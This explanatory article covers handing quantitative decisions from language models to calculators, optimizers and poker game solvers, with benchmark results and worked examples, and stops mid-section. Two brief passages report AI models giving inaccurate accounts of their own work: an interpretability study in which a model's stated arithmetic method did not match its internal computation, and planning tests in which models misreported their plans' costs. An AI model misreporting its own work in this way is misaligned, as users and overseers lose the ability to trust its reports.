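# Handing quantitative decisions from general language models to specialised solvers

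## Expected value, solvers and the steps of a hand-over

Handing a quantitative decision to a solver means that a language model deals with the words of the problem and another program does the calculation. The language model is a general model, which can discuss a bet, a drug dose or a delivery route fluently but wasn't built for the decision at hand. A solver is built for only one class of formal problem, such as equations, optimization problems or games. A system that joins the two is a hybrid system. The delegation layer is everything between the user and the solver: choosing the tool, writing out the problem, checking it and passing back the result.

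Solvers calculate more reliably than general language models, but the hand-over can introduce new errors. If the solver is given the wrong problem, its exact answer may do more damage than a rough answer to the right problem.

### What a wrong number costs

The expected value of a choice is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. One poker decision is enough to show how it works. The pot holds $100 and an opponent bets $50. The player can fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands. Calling costs $50 and stands to win $150, the original pot plus the opponent's bet. If *p* is the chance of winning and no more betting follows, then

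expected value of calling = *p* × $150 − (1 − *p*) × $50 = $200*p* − $50.

Folding is worth zero from this point on, since whatever the player put in earlier is gone either way. So the call breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. At 30% it is worth +$10, and at 20% it is worth −$10. An error in estimating the chance matters only if it moves the estimate across the break-even point. A player who estimates 20% when the true chance is 30% folds and gives up $10 on average. The same ten-point underestimate loses nothing if the true chance is 60%, because the player still calls at 50%.

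*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) reserves the term "high-stakes" for decisions that combine large possible losses, financial or emotional, with a high cost of reversing the choice later, such as whether to insure a riverside house against flood. Repetition can also raise the stakes. Ten dollars is a small loss, but software that makes the −$10 call a thousand times a day loses about $10,000 a day, even though no single hand looks alarming. The risk of a rare event also accumulates. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of an earthquake becomes 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, over the 25-year life of a factory. Kunreuther and colleagues round this to 1 in 4 and report that managers take the risk far more seriously in that form.

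Irreversible losses also make expected value a somewhat less suitable guide. It is an average over many tries, and someone who loses an uninsured house to a flood on the first try does not get the others. People are also a low benchmark in such cases. In one experiment that Kunreuther and colleagues describe, only 22% of subjects asked for any probabilities when they judged risky managerial decisions.

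### How a model produces a number, and how a solver does

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, adds one to the text and repeats. It produces numbers the same way, with no separate unit for arithmetic. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Large Language Models*, an account for insurance professionals, likens a calculation done this way to a wild guess. The comparison is fair about the mechanism but too harsh for short sums, which models mostly get right.

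Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed the sum 36 + 59 through the internals of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimated roughly how big the answer should be while a parallel path determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When the model was given the cosine of a large number, its answer sometimes described running a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, so the missing trace doesn't prove that the calculation never happened, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of what it computed.

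Studies of other models describe different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models store numbers along a helix and add them by manipulating it, rather like turning the hands of a clock. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) treats such accounts as partial and describes a collection of heuristics that together produce the answer. Both methods differ from the column-by-column procedure that children learn, which works for numbers of any length.

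When a model writes out its steps (called "chain of thought"), each intermediate result becomes input for the next step, so one long calculation turns into many short ones. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, collected results from more than 100 papers and found that this raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. They then separated planning from execution. They had the model write a formal plan, either a Python program or a set of logical statements, and compared three ways of finishing: the model answered straight from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or an external program ran it. The external program did best in most settings.

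Those were models of 2024 and earlier, and today's are much better at long calculations. The underlying difficulty is one of accumulation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that if each addition is right 90% of the time, a run of 50 additions comes out right less than 1% of the time. Raise the figure to 99.9% and the run succeeds about 95% of the time, which is a vast improvement and still too low for a dosing system. (The sum assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one, so it is pessimistic about models that check their own work.)

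A solver follows a fixed procedure. In Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five on the table. When four shared cards are out and both players' hands are face up, 44 cards remain. A poker calculator tries each one as the last card and counts the wins. If 11 of the 44 win, the chance of winning is exactly 25% and the $50 call breaks even. In a real game the opponent's cards are hidden, so someone has to give the calculator a list of the hands the opponent might hold. The calculator then repeats the count for each hand on the list and averages the results.

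Solvers come in three broad kinds:

- A calculator, the simplest, evaluates a formula or counts cases once it has all the inputs. The poker program above is one, and so is a drug-dose formula.
- An optimizer searches a large set of possible plans, such as delivery routes for forty vans. A feasible plan breaks no constraint, and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones.
- A game solver handles decisions whose outcome depends on what an opponent does in response. It looks for an equilibrium strategy, one from which no player can gain by departing alone; in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, such a strategy also limits the worst-case loss.

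The $50 call needs only a calculator if the player can say which hands the opponent would bet. Deciding how often to call an opponent who may be bluffing and will adapt takes a game solver. The assurance from all three kinds of tool is conditional. For optimizers, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that the system inherits the solver's mathematical guarantees when the formulation is correct. The formulation is the problem as written for the solver, with its variables, objective, constraints and data.

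### Following one call through the chain

A hand-over has five steps, always in this order: route, formulate, solve, report, act. Suppose the player describes the hand to a hybrid system and the true chance of winning is 30%, so calling is right and has an expected value of $10.

| Step | What should happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The delegation layer sends the question to a poker calculator. | The general model answers alone, puts the chance at 20% and advises a fold. |
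| Formulate | The general model writes down the cards, the opponent's likely hands, the $50 cost and the $150 prize. | It enters $100 as the prize and forgets the opponent's bet. The call now seems to lose $5. |
| Solve | The calculator counts the deals and returns 30% and +$10. | It samples 100 random deals to save time. About one such run in nine puts the chance below 25%. |
| Report | The general model tells the player to call, for an average gain of $10. | It takes 30% to mean "you will probably lose" and advises a fold. |
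| Act | The player calls. | The player makes the same call on the next hand, where the bet is $100 and a 30% chance loses $10. |

All of these failures are silent errors, meaning that they produce a normal-looking answer and no error message. Only the sampling failure occurs in the solver, and running the solver for longer fixes it. In the formulation and reporting failures, the solver calculates correctly but the player still wrongly folds.

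### How language models came to use tools

This division of labour predates the current models. In May 2022 AI21 Labs described a design in which a router, a small neural network, sends each request to whichever "expert" module suits it: a calculator, a currency converter, a database, or the general model if nothing else fits. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) tested the calculator route on simple sums phrased in ordinary language. Their language model only had to pick out the numbers and the operation. Trained only on one-digit problems, it made no mistakes in the test on additions of up to nine digits. Without a calculator, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones.

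The calculator in the MRKL tests made no errors, so every remaining error came from the language model passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. A version trained only on questions written with digits ("58 plus 12") scored 15.6% on the same kind of question written in words ("twenty seven plus thirteen").

Late in 2022 two groups independently had the model hand over a whole program instead of a single sum. The model writes Python code that represents the problem, and an interpreter runs it. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) took a standard set of school word problems and replaced one number in each with an integer of up to seven digits. OpenAI's Codex model solved 5% of these when it answered directly and 23% when it reasoned in writing. With the interpreter doing the arithmetic it solved 61%, which still left nearly four in ten wrong. In 16 of the 25 cases they compared,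 the written reasoning was almost identical for the small and the large numbers, so the large numbers lowered accuracy mainly through arithmetic errors, not confusion about the problem.

To see what goes wrong once the arithmetic is reliable, Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of their program-writing system on questions about financial reports. In 47% the model had put wrong values into its variables, in 33% the logic of the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Codex's score also depended on how much of the work it handed over. Using a calculator to correct the sums inside a written chain of thought raised its score on the school problems from 63.1% to 65.4%, while having it write a program from the start gave 71.6%.

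In both of these systems, a person had decided in advance that the tool would be used. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to make that choice itself. They had it insert trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with the calls they had kept. Across three sets of maths problems, the trained model used the calculator for 97.9% of problems. On one set it scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% with its tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger.

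One of the rejected trial calls shows the weak point. The text gave the number of patients who had reached hospital alive as 85, or 23%, and the model sent 85 ÷ 23 to the calculator. The result, 3.70, was correct but irrelevant to the sentence.

Tool use is now standard in leading models, which call calculators, run code and query databases while answering, then interpret the results. The Casualty Actuarial Society presents this to its members as ordinary practice. Companies have also connected models to industrial optimizers. For example, Peran and colleagues cite a Microsoft system that answers supply-chain questions with 93% accuracy.

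As models get better at calculating unaided, they benefit less from a hand-over, though the reduction varies by task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, writing a program instead of reasoning in prose raised Codex's score by 8.5 points on school problems and 24 on one set of financial questions. It raised the stronger GPT-4's scores by 5 and 16 points. When and how to delegate a particular decision therefore depends first on how well the model would do on its own.

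## Measuring how well a general model decides without a solver

A baseline measures how well the general model, with its tools switched off, makes the kind of decision the hybrid system will later make. It needs an outside standard of correctness, which two tests from early 2026 have. In the first, models play thousands of poker hands against a near-perfect program. In the second, they answer planning problems for which an optimizer has already proved which answer is best.

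Earlier tests relied on fixed sets of questions. *PokerBench*, which Richard Zhuang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 11,000 poker situations with solved answers. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and several open models all fell short of optimal play and improved after further training. A fixed set is quick and cheap to run, and models that scored higher on *PokerBench* also won more when they played each other. But a fixed set can't cover the whole game, and it doesn't show how an early mistake affects the rest of the hand.

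### Five thousand hands against a near-equilibrium program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) reports matches between more than a dozen language models and a poker program. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players compete and either may bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each deal, one player puts in a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other puts in twice as much, the big blind. The paper measures results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands (bb/100), so a player who scores −10 bb/100 in a game with a $2 big blind loses $20 every hundred hands.

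The opponent, GTO Wizard AI, is a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium strategy. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by an average of 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands.

Each model played 5,000 hands, and both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds. At each turn the model received a text description of its cards, the shared cards, the chips and the betting so far. It replied with an action, an amount if it was betting, and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no calculator and saw no worked examples.

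| Player (March 2026) | Score in bb/100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 |
| Simple program that always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Simple program that always checks or calls | −241.0 |
| Simple program that acts at random | −284.9 |

Every model lost. The always-fold program, which folds whenever it can regardless of its cards, provides a baseline for judging the losses. It would lose 75 bb/100 if the opponent contested every pot, because it would alternately lose half a big blind and a whole one. It loses slightly less than that because the opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as this program, and GPT-5.3, less than three years newer, lost about a quarter as much.

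Provost and colleagues add that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, presumably against other people rather than on this test. For a sense of scale, GPT-5.3 lost at about three times that rate.

The two GPT-5.4 rows come from the same model at different reasoning settings. Extra-high reasoning, in which the model works through a long chain of thought before it acts, cut its loss by more than two thirds. Running the 5,000 hands at that setting took 636 hours and cost $1,915, or about 38 cents a hand. A baseline measured there is a poor guide to how a product will perform at a cheaper setting.

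### How AIVAT takes luck out of the score

GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning won 29.05 bb/100 in chips, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 20.94. The table shows both losing because its scores include a correction for luck, the action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT).

The idea is to compare each random event with the average of everything that could have happened, and to take away the difference. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, set out the calculation. In simplified form it is

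corrected score = chips won + sum of (average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it),

with one term for each random event whose probabilities the evaluator knows.

The $50 call from the previous section wins $150 with a 30% chance and loses $50 otherwise, so it is worth $10 on average. If the winning card comes, the correction is 10 − 150 = −$140. If a losing card comes, it is 10 + 50 = +$60. Either way, the hand is recorded as +$10, the call's average value.

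The evaluator has to estimate these values, but bad estimates don't bias the result. Suppose the evaluator wrongly values a win at $120 and a loss at −$40. The average before the card is then 0.3 × 120 − 0.7 × 40 = $8. The corrected score becomes 150 + (8 − 120) = $38 after a win and −50 + (8 + 40) = −$2 after a loss. Over many hands, it still averages 0.3 × 38 − 0.7 × 2 = $10, but the gap between a win and a loss shrinks from $200 to $40. The correction averages zero whatever the estimates are, as long as the probabilities are right and the evaluator fixes the estimates before seeing the hand.

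In the GTO Wizard test, the known probabilities are those of the deal and of the program's own randomised choices. The model's choices get no correction, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them. The method also scores the model against every hand that the program might have held, instead of only the hand it did hold. For GPT-5.4 the steps run as follows:

- In chips, it won 29.05 bb/100.
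- Averaged over the program's possible hands, it won 5.52.
- Lucky cards account for 9.59 of that, and lucky choices by the program for another 13.77.
- This leaves 5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84.

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making it three times smaller takes nine times as many hands. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation about threefold, which gives their figure of ten times fewer hands. The saving may be larger than that. In 15 later runs with language models, Li and colleagues' AV-AIVAT study found a median 54-fold cut in variance (the square of the standard deviation), ranging from 24-fold to 86-fold.

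Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.3's score has a standard error of 3.0 bb/100, so its true rate probably lies between −22 and −10 bb/100. The difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-4 is clear, but the test has too few hands to show which of the top three models plays best.

Watching the running score and stopping once one player looks better also makes a false finding more likely. The AV-AIVAT study simulated this with 2,000 players whose true advantage was zero. An observer checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the thirtieth onwards and stopped at the first apparent difference. The observer wrongly declared a difference for 61% of the players. Anyone measuring a baseline should therefore fix the number of hands in advance or use an interval designed for repeated checking.

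### Misread cards and predictable play

Provost and colleagues also examined why the models lost. GPT-5.3, the best of them, misdescribed about 2% of its hands. Usually it mistook two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, which are somewhat stronger because they make a flush more often. For example, it raised with the ace of hearts and the six of spades, and described the hand as having "strong suited playability". All the language models made this mistake at times, and some made worse ones. Claude Opus 4.5 described the shared cards as containing a pair of kings when they included only one king. GPT-4 described three fives as five of a kind, which is impossible with a normal deck.

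These slips can explain only part of the loss. At two misread hands per hundred, each would have to cost 8 big blinds on average to account for all 16. Mistaking the suits rarely costs that much, and sometimes it doesn't change the right action. The 2% figure is also indirect, because it is based on the model's stated reasons, which may not match how it chose.

Most of the remaining loss probably comes from strategy. The models look for the best action with the cards they hold, one hand at a time. An equilibrium player has a plan for every hand it could hold in that position, and mixes strong and weak hands so that its bets don't give its cards away. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an attentive opponent could fold to the re-raise.

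Provost and colleagues call it an expected-value mistake when a player chooses an action that an equilibrium strategy never uses and that is worth less than the alternatives. Such a mistake loses money against any competent opponent. In a frequency mistake, each action is sound in itself, but the player takes it too often or too rarely. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who has noticed the pattern.

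The same thing happens with a bluff. Suppose the pot holds $100 before a final bet of $50, and the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser. The equilibrium response is to call two times in three. A bluff then wins $100 a third of the time and loses $50 two thirds of the time, which averages zero, the same as giving up. A player who never bluffs therefore loses nothing against an opponent who keeps calling at that rate. But an opponent who notices will stop calling, and each winning hand will then earn only the $100 in the pot instead of an average of $133.

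GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so the benchmark detects only mistakes that lose expected value against its fixed strategy. GPT-5.3 could lose considerably more than 16 bb/100 to someone who had studied its habits. This problem doesn't arise in decisions without an opponent, such as choosing a delivery route.

### Newer models, and different opponents

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) is mainly about guiding a model with written poker rules, but for comparison it also reports scores for two newer models playing unaided against the same program. GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0 (standard error 2.8).

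GPT-5.5 therefore lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had (−19.4, with a stated error of 4.1). Slumbot was built for poker and won the field's own competition in 2018, but it may now be weaker at the game than a general model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two never played each other and Slumbot's match took place in 2022, possibly against an earlier version of GTO Wizard AI. If both error figures are standard errors, the gap of 6.2 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Li and colleagues also call the comparison indirect. GTO Wizard AI clearly beats both, but there is no evidence here that sending GPT-5.5's poker decisions to Slumbot would improve them.

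Published scores against GTO Wizard AI seem to stop there. For later models, the evidence comes from matches between language models, which measure how well they play against each other rather than against GTO Wizard AI. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) had ten models from February 2026 play each other without tools, about 180,000 hands each. The models played every series of deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 bb/100 and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9.

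A score of this kind depends heavily on the opponents. Against the other models, Grok 4 won 27.1 bb/100 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. Against GTO Wizard AI in March, the order reversed, and Grok 4 lost 60.0 while Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.1. Playing style may be one reason. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro chose to put money into the pot in 55% of hands and Grok 4 in 92%. A cautious player loses less to a strong opponent but also wins less from weak ones. The conditions also differed, since the Game Arena players started each hand with half as many chips and could see the record of earlier hands in the same series.

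The choice of measure can also change the order. In *Poker Arena* (2026), a June comparison of seven models over 1,000 hands, the model that won the most chips came only fifth on the average of nine skill scores. (A thousand hands is also few enough for luck to have a large say in the chips.)

The most recent poker results are in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026), which uses the same arena and has poker data up to 8 October. It ranks 28 models by Elo, a rating in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. GPT-6 Astra led with 439, and GPT-5.5 had 412. With that gap, GPT-6 Astra should win about 54% of their 100-hand matches, but the margins of error overlap. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon rank above GPT-6 Astra across all the games in the study but have no poker rating yet.

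Elo ratings only compare models with one another, so they wouldn't change if every model improved by the same amount. They show no large jump in poker skill between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but they can't be converted into an expected loss against a solver. Anyone considering handing a current model's decisions to a solver would have to rerun the match against the solver with that model.

### Plans that break a rule, and plans that cost too much

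The poker test needs thousands of hands because a single hand has no answer key, but many planning problems do have one. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) gave six models 200 planning tasks, 20 in each of ten fields. Each task described a business situation in words and included all the numbers. The model had to return a complete plan in a single reply, without writing code or calling a solver.

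For each task, Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, had already found a plan and proved that no better one existed. A separate program then checked the model's plan against every constraint, recalculated its cost or profit, and compared the result with Gurobi's. A feasible plan counted as optimal if its cost or profit was within 0.1% of the best value.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible plans for 65.0% of the tasks. The others managed between 44.5% and 64.0%. No model exceeded 30.5% for plans that were both feasible and optimal. Averages over the six models hide large differences between fields:

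| Field | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Median shortfall of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% | 7.04% (one plan) |

In facility location, the model decides which depots to open and which customers each will serve. The models usually found a feasible plan, and GPT-5.2-pro always did. But all 102 feasible plans were at least 0.80% above the best cost. Tso and colleagues think the models follow sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap depots and serving nearby customers from them. Finding the cheapest plan requires weighing fixed costs against running costs and capacity across the whole network.

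Crew assignment means dividing workers' hours among tasks. Every task needs enough hours from qualified people, and the workload has to stay balanced. Each requirement is easy to meet by itself, but moving hours to fix one task takes them from another. The six models made 120 attempts between them and produced one feasible plan.

These failures do different kinds of harm. Someone will often notice an infeasible crew plan, even if only when a shift has nobody on it. A depot plan that costs 9% too much still works, so the error is easy to miss. On a network that should cost $10 million a year, the median plan would waste about $940,000.

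Some of that 9% may be due to a flaw in the test. The formulation that Tso and colleagues print for facility location allows several depots to share one customer's demand, but their sample task requires exactly one centre to serve each dealership. If Gurobi solved the looser version, its best cost could be lower than that of any plan the models were allowed to give. The baseline's reference answers therefore need to be checked as carefully as the models' answers.

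Tso and colleagues then sorted all 4,314 broken constraints by cause. Project planning accounted for 1,412 of them, mostly because the plan gave tasks too little time. Bin packing accounted for 691, usually because the plan put items into bins that didn't exist. They count both as failures to understand the problem. By contrast, most of the 79 violations in facility location were slight budget overruns in plans that otherwise made sense.

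The too-short tasks came from all six models and occurred in nearly every project-planning problem. Unclear wording may partly explain why models from three companies made the same mistake so consistently. For instance, "runs from period 3 to period 5" could mean that a task lasts two periods or three.

The models also sometimes misreported the cost or profit of their own plans. Depending on the model, this figure was wrong in 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a valid assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes wrote a rate of return as a percentage where the task called for a decimal. Using such figures in a baseline would give the wrong loss.

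Missing answers should be recorded separately. In 22 cases a model returned nothing usable, usually because it had used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 13 of these. Tso and colleagues counted missing answers as infeasible, which is reasonable for a system that has to give an answer. Excluding them raises Claude Opus 4.6's feasible rate from 49.0% to 52.4%.

These results are for models from February 2026, and each model tried each task only once. GPT-5.2-pro's lead over GPT-5.2 (65.0% to 64.0%) amounts to two tasks. Differences between fields are far too large to be chance, so an overall average is of little use to someone who only schedules crews.

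### What to write down

A useful baseline records how often the model errs and how much each error loses, along with the date, the model version and the reasoning setting. The average loss alone isn't enough, because different patterns of error can produce the same average. A poker player who loses 16 bb/100 might make two mistakes per hundred hands that lose 8 big blinds each, or 32 that lose half a big blind each. Finding the few dangerous hands and sending them to a solver may be enough in the first case, but nearly a third of the hands would need the solver in the second. For planning, the equivalent baseline records the share of infeasible plans and the extra cost of each feasible one.

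The test should also record whether the model misread the problem or miscalculated the answer, since a solver can correct only a miscalculation. The tester can have the model write down the inputs before it decides, such as its cards or each depot's capacity, and have a program compare them with the true ones. If the inputs are wrong, the model misread the problem. If they are right but the choice is still worse than the solver's, the model made an error in calculation or strategy. Writing the inputs down may itself prevent some errors, so it is worth running part of the test without this step.

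## Choosing a calculator, an optimizer or a game solver

The right tool for a decision depends mainly on how many options there are and whether anyone will respond to the choice. A calculator is enough for a few options with known probabilities. A team of hygiene inspectors needs an optimizer to find the shortest route round a hundred restaurants, because there are too many routes to list. But if the inspectors follow the same route every month, the owners will learn which day to clean. A game solver would instead return several routes and how often to use each.

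### Calculators

A calculator guarantees correct arithmetic, apart from rounding error and, if it uses simulation, sampling error. Sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. For a true chance of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 random deals and 0.46 with 10,000.

The guarantee doesn't cover the inputs. A king and a ten of different suits win about 60% of the time against a random hand. But if the opponent has just made a large raise, and would do so only with a pair of tens or better, or with an ace and a king or queen, the same two cards win less than a third of the time. A calculator set to use a random hand will still return about 60%.

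Even so, a calculator can help a general model a great deal. In *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) had Qwen 3.5 Plus play 1,000 hands of poker against each of seven simple programs. Unaided, it won 1.5 million chips in total but lost 930,450 to a program that bet according to its calculated chance of winning. The model won 65% of the hands in that match, so it must have lost far more chips on a typical losing hand than it gained on a typical winning one. Li then gave it a simulated chance of winning before each decision, and it won 8.7 million chips in total without losing a match. The model also received the number of chips needed to call, the pot odds and the legal range of raises, so the chance of winning may not explain the whole gain.

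The model still lost to Slumbot, a much stronger poker program, with the calculator's help. The calculator gives a player's chance of winning, which isn't enough to work out how often to bluff.

### Optimizers and the proven bound

In linear programming, the objective (what to maximise or minimise) and the constraints only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up. Suppose a delivery firm has six drivers and $4,500 a day to hire vans. A large van costs $900 and carries 800 parcels, and a small one costs $500 and carries 500. With *L* large vans and *S* small ones, the problem is to

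maximise 800*L* + 500*S*
subject to *L* + *S* ≤ 6 and 900*L* + 500*S* ≤ 4,500, with neither number negative.

If the firm could hire fractions of a van, its best plan would be 3.75 large vans and 2.25 small ones, carrying 4,125 parcels. On a graph, the feasible plans form a polygon, and at least one corner is always optimal. The simplex method, a standard way to solve these problems, moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

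The solver can also prove that its answer is optimal. Multiplying the driver limit by 125 and the budget limit by 0.75, then adding them, gives 800*L* + 500*S* ≤ 750 + 3,375 = 4,125, so no plan can carry more than 4,125 parcels. Anyone can check this sum, although finding the multipliers takes work.

Real vans come whole, which makes this an integer program. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives four large vans and two small ones, which cost $4,600 and break the budget. Rounding down gives three and two, which carry only 3,400 parcels. Branch and bound finds the true optimum by splitting the problem into cases and solving each one with fractions still allowed:

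1. With at most three large vans, the best plan is three large and three small, carrying 3,900 parcels. These are whole numbers, so the firm already has a usable plan.
2. With at least four large vans, the best fractional plan is four large and 1.8 small, carrying 4,100. No whole-number plan in this case can do better than that.
3. Within that second case, two or more small vans break the budget. With at most one, the best fractional plan is 4.44 large and one small, carrying about 4,056.
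4. Splitting once more, exactly four large vans and one small carry 3,700, which is worse than the plan already found. Five large vans use the whole budget and carry 4,000.

The optimal plan is therefore five large vans. After step 2, the best plan found carried 3,900 parcels and the proven bound was 4,100. The difference is the gap, about 5% of the plan's value. If the firm had stopped there, it would have known that its plan was at most 200 parcels short of the best. (It was actually 100 short.)

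The gap matters more in larger problems. Fifty possible depot sites give more than a quadrillion combinations of open and closed depots. Branch and bound discards most of them in large groups, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. A solver that reaches its time limit returns the best plan it has found and the remaining gap. A language model that writes a plan directly gives no bound on how far that plan is from the optimum, so the costly depot plans in ConstraintBench looked fine until they were compared with Gurobi's answers.

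Some optimizers search for good plans without calculating a bound, so they can't prove that a plan is the best, even when it is. Curved relationships, such as a discount that grows with the size of the order, can also cause some methods to stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

An optimal plan can also be fragile, because it often uses up some resource completely. If the price of a large van rises by $10, five of them cost $4,550 and the plan is no longer feasible. The three-and-three plan carries 100 fewer parcels but costs only $4,230 at the new price. A firm that expects prices to change should include that uncertainty in the problem, since an ordinary optimizer treats every number as certain.

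### Game solvers and regret

Many game solvers find an equilibrium strategy through regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with a different action. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit Hart and Mas-Colell with introducing the basic method, regret matching, in 2000. A player keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses at random among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

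*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works through three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the first round, the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player then divides each regret by their sum to get the probabilities for the next round, which are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

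| Round | Player | Opponent | Running regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the third round the player wins, so the other two actions would have done worse and their regret totals fall. The mix is now a third of each action, which happens to be the equilibrium, but the next round will move it away again. The current mix may never settle, but Nebel and Mattmüller explain in *Game Theory* that the average of all the mixes approaches an equilibrium when both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game.

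Suppose that after many rounds neither player has an average regret above some small amount *ε*. This means that no single action, played in every round, would have earned either player more than *ε* extra per round against the other's actual play. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two limits add up. If both play their average mixes, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by switching to something else. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives this as a theorem.

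Poker is too big for plain regret matching, which would need a running total for every complete plan of play, where each plan covers every hand and every sequence of bets. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) solved this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps separate totals for each decision point. A decision point is defined by what the player can see, which is their private cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

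The solver plays both sides. It starts with arbitrary mixes, such as choosing each action equally often, and then repeats four steps:

- At each decision point, it calculates what each action would be worth if both sides otherwise kept to their current mixes.
- It subtracts the average worth of the current mix there. The difference is the action's regret.
- It weights the regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, as though the player had been trying to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part, and it stops the solver from ignoring decisions that its current strategy happens to avoid.
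- It adds the result to the running total and uses regret matching to set the next mix.

The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these local regrets, so reducing each one separately is enough. The solver then returns the average strategy, which at each decision gives more weight to the rounds in which the player's own choices would have reached it. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. In practice CFR converges much faster.

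A game solver needs only the rules, the payoffs, the card probabilities and the bet sizes to include. It doesn't need information about the opponent's habits. Its answer at each decision is usually a mix of actions, such as "call two times in three", so the system around it also needs a reliable way to make random choices.

Using CFR doesn't guarantee a strong strategy. For a thesis, Li trained three versions with modest computing resources, for between 50 and 100 rounds. They lost between 284,650 and 339,000 chips over 1,000 hands against Slumbot, while a simple program that only checked or folded lost 80,450. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, used more than 15 million core-hours. Most builders should use a solver that somebody has already trained and tested.

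### Where equilibrium play stops being safe

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy likewise guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game. In poker the value depends on who acts first, so players swap seats and the two values cancel out.

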